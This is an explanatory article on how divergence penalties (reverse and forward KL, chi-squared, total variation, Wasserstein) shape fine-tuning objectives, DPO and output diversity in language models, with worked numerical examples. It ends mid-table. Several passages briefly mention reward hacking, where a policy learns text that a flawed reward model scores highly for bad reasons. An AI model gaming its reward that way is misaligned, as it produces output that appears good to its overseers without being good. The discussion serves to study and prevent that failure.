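# Choosing the distance measure between distributions in fine-tuning objectives

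## What does a distance between distributions do in fine-tuning, and which ones are used?

Fine-tuning further trains a general language model, which has learned to continue text, to follow instructions, solve problems or imitate a stronger system. The training objective usually combines something developers want more of, such as a high score or a correct answer, with a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Most often, this is how far the tuned model has moved from the model it started as. There are many such measures. Training code mostly uses the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, though researchers have tried many replacements. The choice can matter because a change that is large under one measure may be small under another.

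### Models, references and rewards

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The model therefore also defines a distribution over whole responses, in which the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π.

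*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on examples of good responses, and a frozen copy of this model typically serves as the reference model, π_ref. People then compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on those comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. Finally, reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well.

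Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. For example, in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software accepts or rejects each proof.

### Five places for a distance

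The most familiar place is a penalty for leaving the reference model. Training maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · D(π, π_ref),

which is the average reward of the policy's responses y minus β times the policy's distance from the reference model. The number β is the penalty strength, and a small β allows a large departure. The idea predates large language models: Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, traces it to dialogue agents of 2017. Its purpose in RLHF is partly defensive. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under strong pressure can learn to produce text that scores well for bad reasons. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the KL penalty can reduce this problem, and it remains a key ingredient of RLHF.

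In RLVR, by contrast, many recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, as do some for training agents that use software tools. Lambert reports that the developers of the GLM-5 model removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

A developer can also define the distribution the model ought to have and fit the policy to it. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, give the example of a model that must never curse. The target distribution sets the original model's probability to 0 for every text that contains a curse, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. This preserves the relative probabilities of all acceptable texts, and the distance measures how far the policy is from the target. Kruszewski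 and colleagues build a target in the same way, but exclude incorrect outputs instead of curses. The two uses of a distance overlap, since maximising reward with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to fitting the policy to a target in which the rewards reweight the reference model.

Learning from examples or from a teacher is a third use, though the distance is easy to overlook here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of the tokens in a set of example responses. Lambert's derivation shows that this is the same as minimising the forward KL from the data to the policy, because the two quantities differ only by a constant. Distillation replaces the examples' single "right" token with a teacher model's whole distribution over tokens. The standard loss is the cross-entropy, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split it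 as

−Σ q log π = H(q) + KL(q‖π),

where q is the teacher's distribution and H(q) its entropy. The student cannot change H(q), so what remains to minimise is again a forward KL.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes reverse KL at every token as the default objective. Forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are the other common choices, according to *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026). The choice of distance is separate from the choice of who writes the text. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that student-written text and reverse KL are often paired because both follow from one derivation at the level of whole responses.

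Reinforcement learning also needs a distance because it trains the policy π on batches of responses from an earlier version, μ, often with several updates per batch. The further π moves from μ, the less useful the batch is for estimating how π would perform. Trust-region methods therefore limit the distance between π and μ at each update, in total variation or in KL. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, approximates such a limit by clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio π/μ has left a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that half the average of |π/μ − 1| over tokens drawn from μ equals the total variation, so clipping bounds a one-token estimate of that distance.

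This limit is measured from μ, which moves with the policy, whereas the penalty is measured from the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training. An objective can contain both distances, as in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), which has one reverse KL to the reference model and another to the sampling policy. Lambert sees interest moving towards the sampling policy, since long tool-using sessions tend to fail because the model drifts from it rather than from the starting model.

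Finally, a distance can compare distributions of rewards rather than text, during training or evaluation. These distributions arise when a policy's responses to one prompt receive a range of scores, or when a reward model predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Unlike tokens, scores have an order (0.7 is closer to 0.8 than to 0.1), and some distances take this order into account.

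### The two KL divergences

An example with four tokens shows how the measures differ. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is shown a picture of a small cat and must answer "What is in this image?" with cat, kitten, dog or table. Suppose the reference model gives these tokens the probabilities (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), in that order. Policy A shifts most of the probability to kitten, giving (0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05), while policy B shifts it to table, giving (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85). Most people would call A a small change and B a serious fault.

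Write q for the fixed distribution, whether reference, target or teacher. Reverse KL is

KL(π‖q) = Σ π log(π/q),

the average log-ratio over tokens drawn from the policy. For policy A, the ratio at kitten is 0.85/0.05 = 17, with a natural logarithm of 2.83, and the ratio at cat is 1/17. Kitten contributes 0.85 × 2.83, cat contributes −0.05 × 2.83, and the two unchanged tokens contribute nothing. The total is 2.27 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Policy B has the same numbers in other places and the same total.

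Forward KL turns the ratio round and averages over tokens drawn from q:

KL(q‖π) = Σ q log(q/π).

It also equals 2.27 nats for A and for B, but only because each policy swaps two of the reference model's probabilities. A policy that never produces table and gives the spare 0.05 to cat has probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0). Its reverse KL from the reference is 0.05 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because the sum contains 0.05 × log(0.05/0). Reverse KL becomes infinite in the opposite case, when the policy gives some probability to a token that has zero probability under q. This asymmetry is why KL is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, though practitioners often call it one.

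The opposite case arises in practice with filtered targets. Removing "table" from the reference model's distribution and rescaling gives a target of roughly (0.895, 0.053, 0.053, 0). A language model computes its probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a positive probability. Its reverse KL to this target is therefore infinite however good the model is, while the forward KL is finite (0.05 nats for the unchanged reference model).

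KL can be split into a sum over tokens, which helps explain its popularity. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the reverse KL between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the reverse KLs at each token, along text written by the policy. Na and colleagues write this out for the RLHF objective. Total variation and chi-squared do not add up in this way, so limiting them at each token is a different constraint from limiting them over whole responses.

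### The f-divergences

Both KLs belong to a large family. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and the f-divergence is

D_f(π‖q) = E_q[f(π/q)],

the average of f, over tokens drawn from q, applied to the ratio of the two probabilities. The generator f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. Readers who compare papers should check the order of the arguments. Song and Zheng put the teacher first, and with that order u log u gives forward KL.

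Three other members come up often. Total variation, from f(u) = ½|u − 1|, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, 0.80 for both A and B. Chi-squared, from f(u) = (u − 1)², averages the squared relative change. It reaches 13.55 for both policies, nearly all of it from the one token whose probability has grown seventeenfold. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint m = ½(π + q):

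JS(π, q) = ½ KL(π‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The midpoint assigns nonzero probability wherever either distribution does, so both terms are always finite. The maximum is log 2, about 0.69, and policies A and B both score 0.43. Go et al. and Wang et al. omit the halves from their generators, which doubles every value.

The generator f also determines how the divergence treats tokens with zero probability. For tokens with zero probability under q, Go and colleagues include a term equal to the policy's probability on them times the slope that f approaches for very large ratios. That slope is ½ for total variation and infinite for reverse KL and chi-squared, which makes those two divergences infinite if the policy gives such tokens any probability. For tokens with zero probability under the policy, the divergence depends instead on f near zero, where −log u goes to infinity and the generators of reverse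 KL, total variation, chi-squared and Jensen-Shannon stay finite.

For small changes, the choice among smooth generators hardly matters. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a Taylor expansion in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* to show that each of these divergences is close to ½ f″(1) · E_q[(π/q − 1)²] when the ratios π/q are near 1, so they differ only by a constant factor. Moving one percentage point from cat to kitten gives 0.00100 for reverse KL, 0.00094 for forward KL and 0.00106 for half of chi-squared. Moving eighty points, as in policy A, gives 2.27, 2.27 and 6.78. Total variation is an exception because its generator has a corner at 1 and no curvature elsewhere, so each further point of probability adds the same amount to the distance.

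The α-divergences form a continuous path between the two KLs. In the version Kruszewski and colleagues use,

D_α = (1 − Σ π^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)),

values of α near 0 approach forward KL and values near 1 approach reverse KL. Wang and colleagues number the path the other way, with reverse KL at 0 and forward KL at 1, and so does *APO* (2025), a paper on preference optimisation. *AMiD* (2025) follows the statistician Shun'ichi Amari's scale, which runs from −1 (labelled KL) to 1 (labelled reverse KL). A result "at α = 0.9" therefore means nothing until one knows the convention. On the two scales from 0 to 1 the numberings agree only at α = 0.5, a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, which is symmetric. Strictly between the two KLs, every α-divergence has a finite maximum.

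### Distances that use a cost or an order

Any f-divergence gives policy A and policy B the same distance from the reference model. Swapping the labels "kitten" and "table" turns A into B and leaves the reference model unchanged. An f-divergence depends only on the pairs of probabilities, not on which token each pair belongs to, so the swap cannot change its value.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's or optimal transport distance, takes one more input, a cost c(y, y′) for turning one token into another. A transport plan P specifies how much probability goes from each token to each other token, subject to starting at π and ending at q. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

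W(π, q) = min over P of Σ P(y, y′) c(y, y′).

Suppose the distance from "cat" to "kitten" is 0.2 and the distance from "cat" to "table" is 1. Both policies differ from the reference by 0.80 of probability, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 for A and 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 for B. Whether such a penalty can reflect the meaning of words therefore depends on the distances assigned to pairs of tokens. If every pair of different tokens were at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance would equal the total variation. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that identity in another form: total variation is the lowest probability that paired draws from the two distributions differ, over all ways of pairing them.

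Finding the optimal plan means solving a linear program, which is slow for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The Sinkhorn distance subtracts an entropy term, H(P)/λ, from the quantity being minimized, which favors plans P that are more spread out. Alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix then finds the solution quickly, and as λ grows the result approaches the Wasserstein distance. Because of the entropy term, the form Na and colleagues use gives a value slightly below zero for two identical distributions.

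When the outcomes lie on a line, as rewards do, no search is necessary. The Wasserstein distance with |x − y| as the cost equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, where F(x) is the probability of a score no higher than x. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, builds a whole family of methods on this one-dimensional shortcut. The Cramér distance squares the gap before integrating:

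C(π, q) = ∫ (F_π(x) − F_q(x))² dx.

Tokens have no natural order, so this example places them on a line arbitrarily, with cat at 0, kitten at 0.2, dog at 0.5 and table at 1. The gap is 0.80 over a length of 0.2 for A and over a length of 1 for B, so the Cramér distances are 0.80² × 0.2 ≈ 0.13 and 0.80² × 1 = 0.64. Some authors take the square root of these values.

| Distance | Symmetric? | Maximum | Infinite when | Policy A | Policy B |
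|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | no | none | policy uses a token that q rules out | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Forward KL | no | none | policy rules out a token that q uses | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Chi-squared | no | none | policy uses a token that q rules out | 13.55 | 13.55 |
| Jensen-Shannon | yes | 0.69 | never | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Total variation | yes | 1 | never | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wasserstein | yes, if the cost is | largest cost | never, if costs are finite | 0.16 | 0.80 |
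| Cramér | yes | length of the scale | never, on a bounded scale | 0.13 | 0.64 |

### One bell curve, two peaks

Papers often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. The terms come from a textbook picture, for which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Christopher Bishop's textbook and work by Thomas Minka. Song and Zheng draw a version for distillation, in which the teacher is an equal mixture of two bell curves and the student can only be a single bell curve. Fitting by forward KL gives a wide curve that stretches over both peaks, while fitting by reverse KL gives a narrow curve on one peak, and either peak works equally well.

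For example, suppose the teacher's peaks are at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. One possible student is a wide curve with the teacher's mean and variance, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and another is a narrow curve that copies the right-hand peak. Forward KL is 0.46 nats for the wide student and about 8.3 for the narrow one, because half of the teacher's samples fall around −3, where the narrow student has almost no probability. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, with 0.69 nats against 0.94 for the wide one, because it averages over the student's samples. The narrow student almost never produces samples near −3, so missing that peak matters only because it makes the student twice as dense as the teacher on the peak it covers, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

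The narrow curve leaves out half of the teacher's distribution. The wide curve peaks at 0, where the teacher has almost no probability. In a language model, that peak would correspond to text that no good source would write.

The picture assumes a student too simple to match its target. Go and colleagues note that if the model can represent the target exactly, all of these divergences reach their minimum of zero there, and the choice no longer affects the ideal solution, though it may still affect how easily gradient descent finds it. A language model also may not closely resemble the single bell curve, since, as Lambert remarks, it can have many peaks itself. The picture is also about fitting a target, whereas a penalty measures distance from the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty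 helps determine the target itself, and that a forward KL penalty need not produce a policy that covers every good answer.

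## Which policy does each distance make optimal?

Adding a penalty to the objective changes which policy is optimal, and for most distances a few lines of algebra give that policy exactly. The result is idealized because it assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum. It is still useful for separating the effects of the objective from failures of the training algorithm.

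In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The first response is wrong and has a reward of 0, while the other two are correct and have a reward of 1. The penalty strength β is 0.5.

Without a penalty, any policy that never gives the wrong response is optimal, because every split between the two correct responses earns an average reward of 1. If a single response scored highest, the best policy would produce only that response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every response.

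### The reverse KL optimum

With a reverse KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π r − β Σ π log(π/π_ref).

Both sums weight responses by π, so they can be merged. Writing r as β log exp(r/β) gives

J(π) = −β Σ π log[π / (π_ref exp(r/β))].

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the quantities π_ref exp(r/β) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

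π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Zπ* for the denominator leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

In the example, exp(1/0.5) is 7.39. The three weights are 0.70, 0.29 × 7.39 = 2.14 and 0.01 × 7.39 = 0.07, which sum to Z = 2.92. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.240, 0.735 and 0.025. This policy has an average reward of 0.760 and a penalty of 0.225, so J is 0.535. The unchanged reference model has no penalty but an average reward of only 0.300, so its J is 0.235 lower. That difference equals β times the reference model's reverse KL to π* (0.470 nats).

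Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

A difference in reward therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by an exponential factor. A gap of 1 multiplies them by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β grows, the factor approaches 1 and the optimal policy approaches the reference model.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, as β shrinks to zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. In this example, the resulting probabilities are 0, 0.967 and 0.033. When β is exactly zero, every split of probability between the correct answers is equally good, but in theory even a tiny penalty selects one split.

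### Maximising reward as fitting a target

The objective J contains the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. Because J = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), maximising J minimises a second KL divergence, from the policy to π*. The two problems have the same gradient up to a constant factor, as Kruszewski and colleagues show for verifiable rewards, so they agree at every step of training as well as at the end.

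Korbak and colleagues read π* as the result of Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

On this reading, fine-tuning involves choosing a target and then approximating it, and a developer can fail at either task without failing at the other. Approximating the target does not require reinforcement learning, or even training. For example, if the target is the reference model's distribution with unacceptable texts removed, a developer can sample from the reference model and discard those texts.

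Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without a KL penalty makes the model degenerate, and that methods that fit a target by forward KL get results comparable with those of KL-penalised training, though they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it fits a target, not because it maximises reward. The identity follows from algebra, but this claim is a judgement about which description is more useful. By their own account, the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing settings such as β. It also does not yet explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference model during RLHF.

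### How DPO follows

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula in the opposite direction, to get a reward from a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Any policy that gives every response nonzero probability is therefore optimal for some reward. The obstacle is Z, which is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt.

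Comparisons between responses remove the obstacle. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of preference data, sets the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The term β log Z is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the difference. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference model and the human choices:

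−log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises this loss over a dataset of comparisons. It needs neither a separate reward model nor text sampled during training. In the three-response example, the optimal policy's implicit reward, β log(π*/π_ref), is 0.465 for the second response and −0.535 for the first. These differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do.

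The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. A pair gets more weight the more its implicit rewards favor the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Dropping Z changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, because it shifts the reward by an amount that is fixed for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every group of rewards that differ only by such a shift contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). DPO and RLHF therefore share an optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data suffice to identify the reward. In practice, the two methods can produce different policies, because a finite dataset directly constrains the policy only on the responses it contains.

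The DPO loss contains the logarithm of π/π_ref, rather than some other function of that ratio, because it is derived from an objective with a reverse KL penalty, even though DPO code never computes a divergence from the reference model.

### The optimum for any f-divergence

Now let the penalty be β times any f-divergence, and write u = π/π_ref for the factor by which a response's probability changes. Giving a response slightly more probability earns r and costs β f′(u), where f′ is the slope of the generator f. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot help. The difference r − β f′(u) must therefore equal the same number, λ, for every response that keeps some probability:

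f′(u) = (r − λ)/β.

Here λ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is unrelated to the λ in the Sinkhorn distance. Belousov and Peters (2018) derived this rule for reinforcement learning in general in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, and Wang and colleagues applied it to language models. Solving for u gives these policies for the three responses.

| Penalty | Slope f′(u) | Optimal π/π_ref | Result at β = 0.5 | Result at β = 0.1 |
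|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) | 0.240, 0.735, 0.025 | 0.0001, 0.967, 0.033 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | β/(λ − r) | 0.289, 0.687, 0.024 | 0.068, 0.901, 0.031 |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or 0 if that is negative | 0.490, 0.493, 0.017 | 0, 0.967, 0.033 |

For forward KL at β = 0.5, λ has to satisfy 0.35/λ + 0.15/(λ − 1) = 1. The solution above the highest reward is 1.21, which multiplies the wrong response's probability by 0.41 and the correct ones' by 2.37. For chi-squared, λ is the reference model's average reward, 0.3, as long as no response drops to zero. This multiplies the wrong response's probability by 0.7 and the correct ones' by 1.7.

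A divisor such as Z can replace λ only with reverse KL, because an exponential turns subtracting λ into dividing. Wang and colleagues first write the general optimum with a divisor, but their later form, with λ inside the inverse function, is correct.

The slope of f near u = 0 determines whether the optimal policy can give a response zero probability. For both KLs, the slope falls to minus infinity, so as a response's probability approaches zero, the marginal penalty for reducing it further outweighs any finite difference in reward. The optimal policy therefore gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. For chi-squared, the slope at zero is only −2, so a sufficiently bad response gets zero probability. In the example, this happens when β is 0.15 or less.

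The slope for large u controls how much the probability of a rare response can grow. Suppose that only the third response, which has a reference probability of 0.01, earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.5 its optimal probability is 0.07 with a reverse KL penalty, 0.51 with forward KL and 0.02 with chi-squared. Under forward KL the slope is −1/u, which approaches zero as u grows, so raising the probability further adds almost nothing to the penalty. A forward KL penalty thus keeps the policy from dropping responses that the reference model gives, but does little to limit a rare response that has the highest score. This helps if the rare response is a correct proof, but does harm if the reward model gave it a high score by mistake.

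However, comparisons at the same β can mislead, because near the reference model chi-squared as defined here penalises a small change twice as heavily as either KL. Belousov and Peters include a factor of ½ in their definition. With that factor, the original example gives 0.280, 0.696 and 0.024 at β = 0.5, close to both KL results. Most of the apparent caution of chi-squared in that column of the table therefore came from a stronger penalty rather than a different shape.

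Belousov and Peters also studied α-divergences other than the two KLs. On the scale where forward KL is α = 0 and reverse KL is α = 1, their halved chi-squared is α = 2. When α is much larger, a policy that starts out uniform drops its worst options and spreads its probability evenly over the rest. When α is strongly negative, it favours the single best option and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others.

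The general rule also extends DPO. It can be rearranged to r = β f′(π/π_ref) + λ, and λ cancels when two responses are compared, just as β log Z did. Wang and colleagues based f-DPO on this equation. The method requires f′ to be invertible and to go to −∞ at zero. Chi-squared fails the second condition, so a response's probability can drop to zero, where it no longer determines the reward. Adding a reverse KL term fixes this, and χPO, a method designed to resist reward hacking, uses the resulting mixture.

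### Equally rewarded responses keep their odds

In the general rule, λ is the same for every response to a prompt, so u depends on a response only through its reward. If responses a and b earn the same reward and both keep some probability, their ratios u are equal and

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b).

In the example, the probabilities of the second and third responses stay at a ratio of 29 to 1 under all three penalties and at both values of β. Moving probability between two equally rewarded responses leaves the average reward unchanged, so the penalty alone determines the split. A smooth, strictly convex f makes the penalty smallest when both probabilities change by the same factor.

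*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* applies this to reverse KL. Lowering β raises the probability of all correct answers together at the expense of wrong ones, but never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. This is relevant to why tuned models lose diversity.

The same work warns against assuming that a forward KL penalty fits some target by forward KL. The algebra shows why. Write π* for the optimum under a forward KL penalty and v for the ratio π/π*. Any other policy falls short of the best objective value by

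β Σ π_ref (v − 1 − log v).

Forward KL to the optimum would instead be Σ π* log(π*/π). Only the reverse KL penalty turns into the same kind of divergence from its own optimum, so intuitions about fitting a target apply to it but not to the forward KL penalty.

### Total variation acts as a threshold

The generator of total variation has only two slopes, so f′ has no inverse and the general rule does not apply. Instead, we can move a small amount of probability ε from response y to the response with the highest reward, r_max. This raises the average reward by ε(r_max − r(y)). If y is at or below its reference probability, total variation rises by ε and the penalty by βε, so the move improves the objective only if r_max − r(y) is greater than β.

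Each response therefore keeps all of its probability or none of it, except the responses with the highest reward, which receive whatever the others lose. In the example, the gap is 1 and β is 0.5, so the wrong response loses all 0.70 of its probability. At β = 1.1, no probability would move.

Under total variation, the optimal policy is not unique. Final probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the two correct responses score as well as 0.29 and 0.71, or any split in between. The equal-odds result fails here because the generator of total variation is not strictly convex.

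The total variation penalty also doesn't depend on how rare the response gaining probability was under the reference model. At β = 0.5, the penalty for moving 0.70 of probability to a response that the reference model produces once in a billion samples is 0.35, the same as for moving it to the second response. With reverse KL, the penalty for the move to the rare response would be about 7.1.

### A Wasserstein penalty relocates probability

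Suppose the penalty is β times the Wasserstein distance, with costs c(y, y′) now defined between whole responses. If P(y′|y) is the share of the reference probability at y that moves to y′, the objective becomes

Σ_y π_ref(y) Σ_y′ P(y′|y) [r(y′) − β c(y, y′)].

The choices for different starting responses are independent, so each can be optimised separately. All the probability at y should move to the response y′ that maximises r(y′) − β c(y, y′), or stay where it is if that response is y itself.

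*Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) proves this rule for reinforcement learning with a finite set of actions. An earlier version appears in *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Policy Optimization* (2020). The algebra is the same, but the theorem uses an upper limit on the distance instead of a penalty, with β as the multiplier that enforces the limit. It also replaces the reward with an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average.

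The earlier example of cat, kitten, dog and table illustrates the rule, with the same reference probabilities and positions on the line. Suppose a faulty reward model gives table a score of 1, kitten 0.5 and the other two 0, and β is 0.8. For the probability at cat, staying is worth 0, moving to kitten is worth 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 and moving to table is worth 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.20. It therefore moves to kitten, although table has the higher reward. The probability at dog moves to table, which is closer to dog than to cat, and the probability at kitten stays there. The final policy gives kitten 0.90 and table 0.10.

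Under total variation with the same β, the optimal policy moves the probability of both cat and dog to table, which ends up with 0.95. The Wasserstein penalty does better here because its transport costs make table a distant answer, but if β were below 0.625, cat's probability would move to table as well.

The rule does not depend on the reference probability of the destination, so probability can move to a response that the reference model never produces, if that response scores well and is close to one the model does produce. Under reverse KL and chi-squared, the optimal policy gives such a response zero probability.

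If every move costs 1, the best alternative to staying is worth r_max − β, and the rule reduces to the total variation threshold. Song and colleagues report better results than KL-based methods on many control tasks. In the tasks with discrete actions, however, they mostly charged the same cost for every change of action, so their gains there come from total variation, not from a distance that reflects how similar the actions are. In one useful comparison, on a simulated taxi, performance improved when switching between driving and handling passengers cost four times as much as switching from one direction to another.

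Song and colleagues show that, with a Sinkhorn penalty, the optimal policy spreads the probability at y over all destinations y′ in proportion to exp([r(y′) − β c(y, y′)]/τ), where τ is β times the weight of the entropy term. As that weight shrinks, the probability concentrates on the best destination, as in the Wasserstein case.

### Learning the reward under a general f

All these formulas treat the reward as known, but in RLHF it must be learned from comparisons. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) study how the choice of f affects how far the policy falls short of the optimum during learning. In each of T rounds, their learner receives a prompt, samples two responses and observes which one a person prefers. It then re-estimates the reward and adopts the policy that is optimal for the new estimate. They measure this shortfall as regret, which is the gap between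 the policy's value and the best value of the penalised objective, summed over all rounds.

The proof uses the fact that the objective is flat at its peak, so a small error in the estimated reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. Wu and colleagues bound the loss in each round by C/β times an average squared error, where C depends on f. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t after t rounds, so their sum over T rounds grows like log T. Their first algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose reward is uncertain, achieves regret of order log T for any f that meets the conditions.

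Calculating that bonus takes a lot of computation, so their second algorithm samples responses whose optimal probability would change most if the reward estimate were wrong. With reverse KL, these are the responses that the current policy favours. The algorithm also draws some pairs with one response tilted towards high estimated reward and the other towards low, in case the estimate is far off. Its policy comes within order 1/T of the best objective value. Wu and colleagues say these are the first such guarantees for online RLHF with a general f-divergence.

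The guarantees need strong assumptions. The true reward must belong to a finite set of candidates, the reference model must give every response nonzero probability, and f must be infinitely steep at zero. The last condition excludes total variation and pure chi-squared, but not the mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL.

The divergences differ in the constant C, which is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)) over responses and candidate rewards. It is 1 for reverse KL and less than 1 for the mixture. For forward KL it is the largest ratio π/π_ref, so C would be at least 50 in the earlier example where one rare response grew fiftyfold. Forward KL lets rare responses grow so easily that small errors in their estimated reward can move a great deal of probability.

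Wu and colleagues conclude that the mixture has a tighter guarantee than reverse KL. In their simulations, which used ten possible actions and no language model, the mixture also ended closer to its own optimum than reverse KL did to its own. But the mixture is reverse KL plus a further penalty, and doubling f halves C, just as doubling β halves 1/β, so part of the mixture's advantage must come from a stronger penalty. The comparison also measures each method against its own objective, so a smaller gap means that the learner came closer to the policy its penalty makes optimal, which may not be the policy with the better responses.

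## Is the reverse KL to blame when tuned models lose diversity?

Fine-tuned models usually give less varied responses than the models they started from. The reverse KL, the cause given in many papers, probably contributes, but some of the largest drops in diversity occur in training stages that don't use it.

### Where the diversity goes

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but its responses were less diverse. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reported that SFT and reward-based tuning differ in how they affect the variety of a model's token predictions and the variety of its whole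 outputs.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish the weights from every training stage. The Think line is trained to reason step by step, using examples that two other models wrote. The Instruct line is trained to answer directly, using a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

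Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and scored the variety of the final answers in four ways. They counted distinct word sequences, measured the distance between sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and used a classifier to detect contradictions between answers. They also computed the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers and ranges from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if all are unrelated.

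The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On story prompts, however, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a study that measured only wording would have reported a gain in diversity.

This table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

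| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
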